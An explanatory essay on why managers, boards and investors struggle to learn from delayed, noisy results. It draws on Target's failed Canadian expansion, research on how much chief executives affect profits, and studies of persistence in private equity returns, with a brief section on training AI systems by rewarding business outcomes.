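# Learning from late and unclear results in management, strategy and entrepreneurship

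## What makes business results hard to learn from?

Learning from feedback means changing how one makes decisions based on how earlier ones turned out. It works well in some fields but is hard in management, strategy and entrepreneurship, where results take quarters or years to arrive, depend on competitors, the economy and luck as well as on the decision, and sometimes never show who was right. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied how much people learn under these conditions. AI developers now face the same question, since they train many of their systems by rewarding good results and have begun to give those systems business work.

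### One decision, followed to its end

In January 2011 the American retailer Target committed to opening its first stores outside the United States. Target (2011) agreed to pay C$1.825 billion for the leases on up to 220 Canadian sites of the discount chain Zellers, and planned to open 100 to 150 stores there in 2013 and 2014. It expected returns similar to those of its new American stores, and expected the Canadian stores to add to earnings in their first full year of operation.

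The first three stores opened in March 2013, and most of the planned 124 were open by the autumn. Shoppers found many shelves empty. In February 2014 Target reported a loss of $941 million on its first year in Canada. Its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, left that May, and the head of the Canadian business, Tony Fisher, left two weeks later. In January 2015 the new chief executive, Brian Cornell, decided to close all 133 stores, which employed about 17,600 people, because Target could find no realistic scenario in which they made a profit before 2021 (Target, 2015). By then the Canadian operations had lost about $2 billion before tax, according to MPR News' *Target's Canadian exit puts some MN jobs at risk* (2015). Target expected the exit to bring a charge of about $5.4 billion, mostly for writing down its investment.

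It is hard to say what a manager should learn from this result, even though it looks as clear as business results ever get.

One reason is feedback delay, the time between a decision and the result that shows whether it was good. For Target in Canada, the delay was three years to the first annual loss and four to the exit. By then Cornell, who had come from PepsiCo, was drawing lessons from a decision he had not made. The results in between were mixed. In August 2014 Fortune (2014) reported that quarterly sales in Canada had risen 63% in a year, to $449 million, while the operating loss had widened from $169 million to $204 million. The sales growth also overstated the improvement, because Target had still been opening stores in the earlier quarter.

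Noise is variation in results that the decision did not cause, including luck. While the Canadian stores were struggling, Target disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal information of 70 million customers in the United States. Geier (2014) listed the breach, missed sales expectations and the Canadian troubles as the burdens on the company when Steinhafel left, so his departure is a poor measure of how badly the Canadian stores alone had done. Cases like this are probably common. Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, argue that management researchers should treat random variation as one of the most important explanations for what happens to organisations.

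It is also hard to work out which of many earlier decisions caused a result, a problem called credit assignment. A year after the collapse, the magazine Canadian Business interviewed close to 30 former employees, and they disagreed about the cause. Steinhafel had told a staff meeting in 2013 that, given another chance, he would renegotiate the property deal. One former employee blamed senior staff's decision in February 2013 to open on schedule although they knew the supply chain was not working. Others described software that was new to the company, into which recruits straight out of school had to enter the details of some 75,000 products. An internal team estimated that about 30% of the information in it was accurate, against 98% to 99% in the American system. The final loss does not show how much each of these causes contributed, and the causes were also linked. The leases meant rent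 on unopened stores, so the timetable was short, and that favoured ready-made software over adapting the system that Target's staff understood.

Nobody observed the counterfactual, what would have happened if Target had decided differently. A slower entry with twenty stores might have made money, or a rival might have used the time to take the best sites.

Results can also be missing for the path a company did take. In the second half of 2014, Target's Canadian stores were finally getting the right stock, and former employees told Canadian Business that the company was turning into an almost normal retailer. Target's chief executive, Brian Cornell, closed the venture six years before anyone could check the forecast that it would make no profit until 2021, so no result will ever show whether he was wrong. Results are also lost when a buyer absorbs a company into its own accounts, or when a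 new chief executive drops a strategy midway.

The 2011 forecast that the stores would add to earnings in their first full year was wrong by roughly a billion dollars, and a forecaster could learn something from that. But it is still unclear whether entering Canada was a bad idea or a reasonable idea badly carried out, and the two explanations imply opposite advice for the next time a chain's store leases come up for sale.

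In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986) made much the same point in reply to economists who argued that experience would cure people's errors of judgment. They wrote that effective learning needs accurate and immediate feedback, which managers, entrepreneurs and politicians often lack. Results are often late and variable, and people often can't see what another decision would have produced. Tversky and Kahneman added that most important decisions are unique, as Target's first entry into a foreign country was.

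### Kind and wicked environments

In 2001, the decision researcher Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments. Feedback in a kind environment is accurate, plentiful and connects each outcome to the judgment that produced it, while feedback in a wicked environment is poor, misleading or absent. He gives the example of an early twentieth-century New York physician who had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever before other symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between examinations, so he infected the people whose illness he then correctly predicted, and each case seemed to confirm his skill.

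Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) made the idea more exact in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they apply the lesson. If the two differ only by random error, the environment is still kind and more observations help, although heavy noise can make prediction less accurate than in some wicked environments. If the two differ systematically, more observations may only make the person more confident in the wrong conclusion. Target's sales forecasts for Canada had this second problem. Planners in Minneapolis treated the Canadian stores like established American ones, but each store had to win customers from existing rivals, and decades of good American data did not help with that.

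Learners' own reactions can also make results hard to learn from. In the hot stove effect, a person stops choosing an option after a bad result, and so never collects the evidence that might correct the first impression. For example, a retailer that leaves a country after two poor years doesn't see whether its results there would have improved.

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment and Gary Klein studied the good snap decisions of fire commanders, but they came to largely agree about expert intuition. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must have stable relationships between cues that a person can identify and the events that follow, which the paper calls high validity. The person must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".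 An uncertain environment can still have high validity. In poker, for example, good play reliably improves the odds even though it loses many hands. A person's confidence is no substitute for the two conditions, because it reflects how consistent the available information is more than how good it is.

Chess satisfies both conditions almost perfectly. The rules never change, a game ends within hours, and players can return to the position where they went wrong and try another move, which managers cannot do. Even so, Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that reaching master level takes 10,000 hours. Weather forecasting comes close to meeting both conditions. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), Hogarth used the meteorologist as a model of a kind setting. Forecasters can check a temperature forecast the next day, they do so hundreds of times a year, and the forecast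 does not affect the weather. They do less well with hail than with routine temperature and rain.

Inventory results are moderately hard to learn from. A buyer orders stock, sees within days or weeks what sold, and repeats this for thousands of products. But when a product sells out, the buyer learns that demand was at least as large as the stock, not how much larger. Target Canada stocked its stores noticeably better once it had a year of Canadian sales history.

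Feedback on corporate strategy is among the slowest and least clear in business. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that finance professionals and intelligence analysts get on their long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and the same is true of feedback on a market entry. They also warn that people can be expert in only some parts of a job. Someone who is very good at the short-term parts, where feedback is ample, may carry the resulting confidence over to the long-term parts. Target had decades of experience running American stores, and Canadian Business reports that even as its leaders reviewed the failing supply chain, they felt that no team in retail was better placed to turn things round.

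### How many results it takes

Suppose a manager makes yes-or-no calls, such as whether to launch a product, and each call eventually turns out right or wrong. A coin gets half of them right. A manager with a real but modest edge gets 55%. How many resolved calls does an observer need to tell the two apart? A common standard allows the observer to mistake a coin for a skilled manager 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and asks that the observer recognise the skilled manager 80% of the time (80% power). The number of calls is then

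n = [(1.645 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 616,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Call it 620. In 620 calls a coin gets 310 right on average, give or take about 12. To pass the test a manager needs 331, and the 55% manager, who averages 341, gets there four times in five.

At ten decisions with known results a year, 620 decisions take 62 years. A 60% success rate would be detectable after about 150 decisions, which still takes fifteen years. The same applies to managers testing whether one of their own habits, such as always entering a market by acquisition, does better than chance.

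The decisions also have to be independent. Target Canada had 133 stores, but they shared a brand, a supply chain and a faulty product database, so they count as much closer to one result than to 133.

This calculation assumes that the learner sees only "right" or "wrong", but people usually see more. Target's staff needed only one failed launch, not 620, to discover that product dimensions were in inches where the software expected centimetres. When people can see what caused a failure, one case can teach them a lot. The calculation applies to judgments where they cannot see the cause, which include most decisions about which country to enter, or whether to enter one at all.

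Many results come as amounts, such as profit or growth, and for those a second formula is more useful. Treat each result as the sum of a manager's skill, which stays the same, and noise, which is fresh each time. Let s be the variance due to skill (how much managers really differ) divided by the variance due to noise. Averaging n results leaves the skill part alone and divides the noise variance by n. The share of the variation in those averages that reflects skill, known as their reliability, is therefore

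reliability = ns / (1 + ns).

| Skill variance ÷ noise variance (s) | 1 result | 5 results | 20 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Reliability reaches one half when n equals 1/s. The bottom row roughly matches the yes-or-no calls. If managers' true hit rates average 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, s is about 0.01, and a ranking based on a hundred resolved decisions is half skill and half luck.

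Reliability is also the fraction of a past lead that one should expect to last. With s at 0.25, a manager whose single year came in ten points above average should be expected to come in two points above average the next year. This is regression to the mean. Less extreme results tend to follow extreme ones because an extreme result usually contains luck that does not repeat. ESMT Berlin's *The luck bluff* describes research by the strategy scholar Chengwei Liu, who found that musicians who had topped the Billboard chart fell to middling positions with their later singles. People tend not to allow for this. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who read fluently at the age of four. Most people guess that her grade average is as impressive as her early reading, though the two are only weakly related.

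Both formulas also assume that the observer sees every result. Selection bias is the error that comes from seeing only some cases, often the survivors. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of new ventures. Failed entrepreneurs disappear from view, so anyone who judges the odds of success from the founders still in business will overestimate them, however many of those founders they interview.

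### Training an AI system on outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually a neural network, by rewarding the results of its actions. The system attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Developers typically apply it to language models after training them to predict text. The method works best when a computer can check the result. A chess program can play itself millions of times, and a coding model's program can be tested within minutes. These tasks meet the conditions for skilled intuition more fully than any human profession does.

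A reward for a successful market entry would arrive years after the actions it rewards, as one number for thousands of them. Training a model on it would strengthen the lucky actions along with the good ones. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which forecasts when AI could transform the economy, treats the amount of data a model must process to learn from one such example as a major uncertainty.

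Machines do have some advantages. Kahneman and Klein accept that simple algorithms beat people in noisy, low-validity settings, largely because algorithms apply weak cues consistently and people do not. They attach conditions, including a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and little risk that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. Lending to individuals meets these conditions, and algorithms have largely taken over that decision. The decision to enter Canada does not obviously meet any of them. Copies of one AI system could also pool their experience, so the 620 decisions would not all have to come from one career. But the decisions would still have to be independent, and each would take as long to resolve as it does for a person.

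## How much of a company's results can be credited to its chief executive?

Nobody can tell how much of Target's trouble in 2014 was due to its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, because nobody can observe how the company would have done in the same years under someone else. Researchers have instead studied thousands of executives. Since 1972 they have disagreed about how much of the variation in company profits is due to chief executives, with estimates ranging from almost none to more than a fifth. Most of the disagreement is about how to separate the effect of chief executives from luck.

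### Splitting profits into shares

The usual method is variance decomposition. Researchers collect a yearly measure of profitability for many companies, most often return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of what the company owns. They then try to account for the variation in these figures by adding averages in four steps, first for each calendar year, which picks up booms and recessions, then for each industry, each company and finally each chief executive. At each step, they credit the factor just added with the rise in the share of variation accounted for (R²).

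Suppose a company earned 6% on its assets in each of four years under one chief executive and 10% in each of the next four under another, while conditions in its industry and the economy did not change. Its average return is 8%. The last step replaces that 8% with 6% for the first executive and 10% for the second, and attributes the whole difference to the change of executive. If a patent or a new rival arrived in the same year as the new executive, the method attributes its effect to the executive too.

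The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this line of research in 1972 with a study of 167 large American corporations over twenty years. Changes of leadership accounted for 14.5% of the variation in profit margins, less than industry (28.5%) or company (22.7%). Later estimates have stayed close to that figure, and Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, put the most common one near 15%. In their own sample of about 1,400 American companies from 1993 to 2012, analyzed with the standard method, the year accounted for 2.5% of the variation in results, industry for 9.3%, the company for 25.8% and the chief executive for 18.0%, with 44.4% unexplained.

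These shares depend on the order in which the factors are entered, because a company's long-run average results depend partly on who ran it. When Quigley and Graffin entered the executives first, the share credited to executives rose from 18.0% to 52.8%.

One way to separate a manager's effect from the company's is to follow managers who change jobs. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked slightly over 500 top managers, including finance chiefs and heads of divisions, who had each spent at least three years at two or more of about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Knowing who the managers were raised the explained share of the variation in company policies, such as investment and borrowing, by a little over four percentage points on average. The managers mattered most for acquisitions, diversification, dividends and cost-cutting, and differences in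 their style were associated with differences in profitability. But a board that has already decided to grow by acquisition will look for someone who has made acquisitions, and the manager will then appear to have brought the strategy. Bertrand and Schoar also considered the possibility that boards mistake luck for style, for example by hiring a manager for an "acquisition style" when the manager only happened to be present during a wave of deals.

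### What the method finds in pure noise

In 2014 Markus Fitza, a management researcher then at Texas A&M University, argued that most of the measured executive effect could be chance. Suppose that chief executives make no difference, that each company's annual profit is an independent random draw with variance V, and that each executive serves four years. The average profit under each executive then has variance V/4, so a researcher who gives each executive a separate average will attribute about 25% of the variation in profit to executives who had no effect on it. With a tenure of T years, the share is 1/T.

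This prediction holds in real samples. Quigley and Graffin's sample had 3,627 executives over 20,348 company-years, or 5.6 years each, so random data should show an apparent executive effect of 18%. When they replaced the profits with random numbers and entered the executives first, they got approximately 18%. If the 1,399 company averages go in first, they absorb part of the noise, and the expected share falls to (3,627 − 1,399) / 20,348, or 11%. Quigley and Graffin got 11.0% when they entered the variables in that order.

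Fitza ran this test on the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012, according to Carrier Management (2015). The real profits gave an executive effect of 17.7%, and random numbers with the same average and spread gave 13.3% over 100 trials. He concluded that he could clearly separate from chance an executive effect of between 3.9% and 5.0% of the variation in performance. Fierce Healthcare's *The 'CEO effect' overblown, researcher says* reports his explanation that most chief executives leave before their good and bad luck has had time to balance out.

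Quigley and Graffin accepted the random-number result but not the subtraction. R² rises whenever a researcher adds labels, even useless ones. They used the standard correction, adjusted R², which removes what that many useless labels would be expected to explain. They also used multilevel modelling, which estimates how widely executives differ as a group instead of fitting a separate average for each one.

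| Executive's share of variation in profitability | Real profits | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza in 2014, standard method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, standard method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted R² | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

They seem to be right on this point. Fitza filled the whole dataset with random numbers, so all of its variation was noise. In real profits, industry and company account for a good part of the variation, so less noise ends up in the executives' averages. The correction to the real data is about five points, rather than eleven or thirteen.

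### Luck that lasts

The correction removes only luck that is fresh each year, and much of the luck in business lasts longer. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who became chief executive of General Motors and inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches that dated from before her time. A new chief executive may also launch a product that a predecessor developed. They concede that their method counts such events as the executive's effect, but expect them to cancel out over many executives, because luck hides real differences as often as it creates false ones. That argument is weak because, if luck is unrelated to skill, the variance of results is the variance of skill plus the variance of luck. Lasting luck therefore increases the spread of executives' averages, however many executives are studied.

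If half of each year's luck carries over into the next, the variation between executives' averages in the four-year example rises from 25% to about 52% of the total, even though executives still have no effect. Multilevel models do not remove this problem, because lasting luck makes the years under one executive resemble each other, and the models measure that resemblance.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, argued that under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects a company's performance, the chief executive's effect is almost indistinguishable from chance, whatever the estimation method. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, built a multilevel model that allows a company's performance to carry over from year to year. They rejected both Fitza's near-zero conclusion and a newer technique that had produced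 much larger effects than the standard method.

How much a board can learn from an executive's record depends on which estimate is right. Suppose the board knows what is normal for its company and industry and has five years of results under one executive. If Quigley and Graffin's multilevel shares are correct (21.8% executive, 50.9% unexplained), the reliability formula implies that about two thirds of the variation between such five-year records reflects the executives. If Fitza's 3.9% is correct, the figure is about a quarter.

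### Does knowing the executive improve a forecast?

A lucky streak can make a chief executive seem to matter in the years it covers, but it does not help predict results in other years. Researchers can therefore test the executive effect by fitting a model to some of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, published in Management Science in June 2025, did this for 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. Adding information about the executive to information about the company did not substantively improve predictions on data the model had not been fitted to, and close to 100 alternative models produced the same result.

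That forecasting result would be expected if executives do not matter, but also if they do and a few noisy years and a short list of personal details are too little to identify the good ones. *Contextualized CEO Effect*, an undated seminar paper, slightly supports the second explanation. Giving its neural networks text about the executive's biography and the company's situation raised the share of performance they explained in unseen data by 3.54 percentage points. A preprint, *Replication Study of "The Use of Variance Decomposition"*, repeats Fitza's study with machine learning on data from 1999 to 2024. Company finances dominated short-term predictions, while the weight on executive characteristics grew until the third year and then levelled off. If that weight reflects real influence, an executive's effect takes about three years to show in results. There are two reasons to doubt this.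 One of the characteristics was pay, which depends on past results, and Quigley and Graffin found that the executive effect fell substantially when they measured performance two or three years later.

### Hospital stays and deaths

A better design uses events that take the chief executive away from work for reasons unrelated to the business. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2012), in *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, matched Danish hospital records to the accounts of 8,798 companies from 1995 to 2007. They compared the same company under the same executive in years with and without a hospital stay, so the executive's average skill or luck didn't affect the comparison. Chief executives spent at least one day in hospital in 4,943 of the 76,354 company-years, and five days or more in 1,581.

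Chief executives' hospital stays of under five days had no detectable effect. Companies whose chief executive was away for longer earned 1.2 percentage points less on their assets than was normal for their industry. With company and executive held constant, a ten-day stay cut operating profitability by 4%, which would reduce a return of 9.4% to about 9.0%. Executives of thriving companies might stay in hospital longer, or those of struggling ones might discharge themselves early, so the researchers predicted the length of each stay from how often the same illness led to long stays across Denmark. The result held. Hospital stays by other senior managers had no detectable effect.

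The published version, *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020) by Bennedsen and colleagues, covers 12,753 companies from 1996 to 2012 and reports larger effects for younger chief executives, growing companies, family-controlled companies and industries that depend on skilled staff. The finding that other managers do not matter may be specific to this study's design. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle applied variance decomposition to 2,687 American chief executives and 11,501 other top managers, and found that the other managers' effects were smaller than the chief executives' but still important.

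This is the most convincing evidence that chief executives affect profits, but it addresses a narrow question. The average company in the 2012 draft had sales of about $25 million, so its chief executive probably handled many things that Target's would delegate. A two-week absence also shows what a company loses when nobody is there to run it day to day, but reveals little about whether the executive chose the right market five years earlier.

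Deaths are rarer (0.2% of company-years in the Danish data), but the absence is permanent. In a 2010 draft, Bennedsen and colleagues found that profits fell after a chief executive's death and also after a death in the chief executive's immediate family, when the executive was still in post but presumably distracted. The deaths of board members had no such effect.

Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, looked instead at how share prices moved when a chief executive died. The price change over the following days reflects investors' estimate of what the executive was worth compared with the likely successor. Share prices tended to rise when old chief executives died, and Jenter and colleagues conclude that many chief executives reduce shareholder value. The reactions also predicted how operating performance changed afterwards, so some investors could apparently tell good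 executives from bad ones, perhaps by watching what they did as well as the company's profits.

### Companies that stay on top

Whether a company's decade at the top of its industry is better evidence of skill than an executive's four good years depends on how long luck tends to last. Suppose there are 5,000 companies, none of them better than another in the long run, and 1,000 start in the top fifth for profitability. If ranks reshuffled completely every year, only one or two of the 1,000 would stay in the top fifth for five years in a row. Now suppose that any company in the top fifth has a 70% chance of staying there the next year, because contracts, brands and fashions outlast a single year. About 240 companies would then stay there for five years in a row, and 40 for ten. The expected number would fall to one after roughly twenty years.

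Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed did this kind of calculation in *How Long Must a Firm Be Great to Rule Out Chance?* (2012), using the actual rates at which American companies moved between ranks from 1965 to 2008. They found more long-lasting top performers than chance would produce. So some companies do have lasting advantages, but a good run of five or ten years is poor evidence that a particular company is one of them. Even a lasting advantage could come from a patent or a location rather than from management.

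Selection bias also makes risky strategies look better than they are, as the organisation theorist Jerker Denrell explained in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Suppose cautious companies earn 5% every year, while bold ones are equally likely to gain or lose 20%, and the losers go bankrupt. Bold companies earn nothing on average, but someone who surveys the survivors will find bold companies earning 20% and cautious ones 5%, and will recommend boldness.

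### Paying and dismissing executives for luck

Boards can remove some of the luck from a chief executive's record by comparing the company with its competitors. When the oil price rises, for example, oil companies generally do better, and no single chief executive caused the rise.

In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether boards pay chief executives for results outside their control. They isolated the part of profits that came from oil prices, exchange rates and industry-wide conditions. Pay rose about as much for a dollar of that profit as for any other dollar. Boards with a large shareholder among their members rewarded luck less, which suggests the problem was partly weak supervision and not just the difficulty of telling luck from skill.

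Dismissals show a similar pattern. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan examined 3,365 departures of American chief executives between 1993 and 2009. They found that a fall in the industry's performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the probability that a board would force its chief executive out. A reading more charitable to boards is that hard times reveal weaknesses in a chief executive that good times had hidden. *Predicting forced CEO turnover using machine learning*, by Zeng, Lu and Berkman, disagrees with Jenter and Kanaan's finding, because its model's predictions fit boards that fully adjust for industry performance. This evidence is less direct, since it is inferred from a predictive model, while Jenter and Kanaan measured the link between industry downturns and dismissals.

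## Does an investor's track record show skill?

A board sees each chief executive do the job once, but investors choosing between private equity firms have more evidence, because each firm raises a series of funds and its investors can calculate the return on each. Researchers can use these records to measure persistence, the degree to which those who did well before do well again, and to ask whether it comes from skill.

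A private equity firm collects money from investors such as pension funds and university endowments, buys companies or shares in them, and tries to sell at a profit. Buyout funds take control of established companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Venture capital funds buy minority stakes in startups. A fund normally runs for about ten years. The firm buys in the early years, sells in the later ones, and passes the proceeds to its investors after taking its fees. Nobody knows the final result until the firm has sold the last company, which often takes longer than ten years. But the firm usually asks investors to commit to its next fund three to five years into the current one.

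A fund that doubled its investors' money during a stock market boom may have done worse than the market. The public market equivalent (PME) accounts for this by comparing the fund with a stock index. Analysts grow every payment into and out of the fund at the index's rate of return up to a common date, then divide the total paid out by the total paid in. Suppose investors put in $100 million and get $200 million back eight years later, and the index would have turned their $100 million into $160 million. The PME is 200/160, or 1.25, so they have 25% more than the index would have given them. If the fund still owns companies, analysts count their estimated value as a final payment to investors.

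### How often good funds repeat

*Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,337 American funds (929 buyout and 1,408 venture) that began investing between 1984 and 2015. The data came from investors' bookkeeping, so firms could not leave out their bad funds. The researchers ranked each fund by PME against funds of the same type and year, and checked how the same firm's next fund ranked.

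If a firm's past results did not predict later ones, a quarter of the firms with a top-quartile fund would have their next fund finish in the top quartile too. The actual share was 35.4% for buyout funds and 45.1% for venture funds. Venture funds averaged a public market equivalent (PME) of 2.22 when the firm's previous fund had finished in the top quartile and 0.75 when it had finished in the bottom quartile. For buyout funds, the averages were 1.29 and 0.97.

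Investors could not have acted on those figures, because they use final results (or, for unfinished funds, results at the end of 2020) that did not exist when the next fund was raising money. So Harris and colleagues also ranked the previous funds by their interim results about six months before the next fund started to invest. The table compares the two rankings for funds that started after 2000.

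| Funds starting after 2000 | Previous fund ranked by final result | Previous fund ranked by interim result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyout: top-quartile firms that repeated | 33.6% | 24.0% |
| Buyout: average PME after a top / bottom-quartile fund | 1.27 / 0.96 | 1.17 / 1.18 |
| Venture: top-quartile firms that repeated | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| Venture: average PME after a top / bottom-quartile fund | 1.86 / 0.80 | 1.37 / 1.05 |

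When firms are ranked by interim results, persistence disappears for buyouts and shrinks for venture capital. Of the 125 buyout firms in the top quartile, 30 repeated that ranking, and chance alone would give 31. Of the 168 venture firms in the top quartile, 51 repeated it, against 42 by chance, give or take about six. The gap between the venture public market equivalents (PMEs) of 1.37 and 1.05 is statistically significant and large enough to matter to an investor.

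One reason is that interim results are noisy. Three or four years in, most of a fund's value is in companies it has not yet sold, and how they will turn out is still uncertain. Only 54% of the buyout funds that were in the top quartile at fundraising finished there, and about 40% of those in the third quartile finished above the median. Exaggeration by firms is probably not the main cause, since Harris and colleagues cite evidence that the estimated values are, if anything, a little low on average.

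The other reason is that firms choose when to raise money, and they rarely do so when their results look poor. After 2000, only 39 of 383 buyout funds followed a fund that was in the bottom quartile when the new fund was raised, but 59 followed one that was in the bottom quartile by final results. Investors therefore see mostly records that looked good at the time of fundraising, a selection bias that Harris and colleagues' careful data cannot remove. Some of the firms with strong figures are also at a temporary high, so their results should be expected to regress towards the mean.

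Newer findings are mostly similar. *Predicting Outperformance in Private Assets*, by the investment writer Swedroe, describes a June 2025 paper by Lloyd Han and colleagues on funds from 1985 to 2024. They found persistence in final results, but for private equity it appeared only after a fund had paid out most of its assets. Hamilton Lane, an investment firm, reports that over the last 20 years top-quartile persistence has been greatest in venture capital, growth funds and real assets, and least in buyouts and credit.

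*Private Equity's Advantage Is Shifting, Not Shrinking* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, gives the most optimistic account. It attributes more of today's buyout returns to how well firms run the companies they own, a skill that should carry over from fund to fund and widen the gap between managers. BCG puts the chance of repeating a top-quartile result between 2007 and 2012 at about one in three, close to the 33.6% that Harris and colleagues found using final results. Most funds recent enough to show a change since then have not finished.

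### Skill, noise and overlap

Researchers can sometimes tell that some firms are skilled without being able to tell which ones. Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, illustrate this with 60 firms that make two investments each. Half of the 120 investments succeed. If all the firms were equally good, about 15 would have two successes, 30 would have one and 15 would have none. Suppose the split is 20, 20 and 20 instead. Successes then cluster by firm more than chance allows, so the firms must differ. (With only 60 firms this could be a fluke, but the same proportions among thousands could not.)

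The even split would occur if firms' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In that case, a firm with two successes out of two has a 70% chance of being in the best third. Its next investment has a 75% chance of succeeding, compared with 83% for firms that truly are in the best third. This example overstates how much can be learned from a track record, because real differences between firms are much smaller relative to the noise.

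Korteweg and Sørensen divide persistence in fund returns into three parts. Long-term persistence is the lasting difference between firms in expected returns. Investable persistence is what an investor could gain from that difference by looking at past results. Spurious persistence is the similarity between the returns of a firm's funds that arises only because the funds run at the same time. If a firm has two funds that both hold emerging-market companies from 2001 to 2009, a boom in those markets will lift both, and the firm will look consistently good.

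They model a fund's ten-year return, after fees, as the sum of three things: the firm's skill, which adds the same amount every year; a shock to the firm in each year, which hits all the funds it is running; and luck that belongs to that fund alone. Write σ²γ, σ²η and σ²ε for the variances of these three. Skill counts ten times over, so its contribution to the variance of a ten-year return is 100σ²γ, and the total is

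variance of a fund's return = 100σ²γ + 10σ²η + σ²ε.

For two funds of the same firm that overlap for N years,

covariance = 100σ²γ + Nσ²η.

An investor's funds share some luck when they overlap, so funds that overlap for eight years should have more similar returns than funds that overlap for two. Extending that pattern back to an overlap of zero leaves the similarity due to skill. Research on chief executives has struggled to remove luck that lasts for several years, but this method can remove it for investors, at least when their funds share it.

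Korteweg and Sørensen applied the model to 1,924 finished funds that started between 1969 and 2001, run by 831 firms around the world. Lasting differences between firms were large. A firm at the 75th percentile of skill could expect to earn roughly 7 to 8 percentage points a year more than one at the 25th. Spurious persistence was also large, with overlap accounting for an average of 44% of the resemblance between a firm's successive funds.

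The good firms were hard to identify, however, because skill accounted for only about 5% of the variance in venture funds' returns and 14% in buyout funds' returns. By the reliability formula used earlier, skill accounts for about 21% of the variance in venture firms' five-fund averages, and luck for the other 79%. Skill's share reaches half after about 19 venture funds or six buyout funds. Using a fuller model that allows for venture's few enormous winners, Korteweg and Sørensen concluded that investors need to see 25 or more funds to identify the top venture firms with reasonable certainty.

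No firm comes close to that. The median venture firm in their data had raised one fund, and about 95% had raised five or fewer. Their calculation also assumes that funds do not overlap, so 25 funds would take 250 years. A venture firm with five past funds and a top-quartile average has a 37% chance of truly being a top-quartile firm, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random. For a buyout firm with the same record, the chance is 47%. Even after 50 funds, a venture firm's chance would be only 53%.

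The share due to skill also varied by startup stage, at about 2% for early-stage venture funds and 14% for late-stage ones, though each estimate rests on fewer than 200 funds. One would expect a lower share for early-stage funds, since their investments take longest to resolve and have the most extreme results.

Judging a firm by its individual deals instead of its whole funds does not solve the problem. A firm with three funds might have 45 deals, but deals made in the same years share the same market, just as Target's 133 Canadian stores shared a supply chain. Juergens, Braun and Dong, in *Do You Get What You See in Private Equity?*, extended Korteweg and Sørensen's model to individual deals and allowed firms to differ in how much risk they take. The gap in returns relative to the market between firms at the 75th and 25th percentiles of skill was 23% to 26% for deals and 17% to 21% for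 funds. Those figures are before fees, so they are not comparable with the 7 to 8 points a year that investors would see. Firms that took more deal-specific risk did not earn higher expected returns. Juergens and colleagues still concluded that, because of noise and overlap, investors need a considerable number of observations to learn which firms are skilled.

### Is venture capital the more persistent or the noisier?

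Korteweg and Sørensen found that track records are least informative in venture, while Harris and colleagues found that venture is where success repeats. Most of this conflict comes from the difference between judging a group of firms and judging a single one. Harris and colleagues averaged over hundreds of funds. A group of 168 venture funds can clearly outperform a group of 45 even if nobody can tell which of the 168 were run by skilled firms. An investor can profit by spreading money over dozens of firms with good records, but can learn little from one firm's last fund about whether that firm is skilled.

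The two papers also measured returns differently. Korteweg and Sørensen mainly used the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which a fund's payments in and out balance. This rate can be extremely high when a fund sells one winner early, as many venture funds did during the dot-com bubble. When Korteweg and Sørensen used the ratio of cash returned to cash invested, which is closer to the PME, lasting differences were slightly larger between venture firms than between buyout firms. The share of variance due to skill rose from 5% to 15% in venture, but was still higher in buyouts, at 23%.

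Some of the remaining persistence comes from overlap between funds. Harris and colleagues note that successive venture funds often invest in the same companies, but they did not adjust their rankings for this. As a check, they tried to predict each fund's performance from the fund two before it. The earlier fund's interim PME still predicted venture results, and it did not predict buyout results over the whole period. This makes it less likely that overlap alone explains venture persistence, but does not rule it out, because a firm that raises a fund every three years will have some overlap even between funds two apart.

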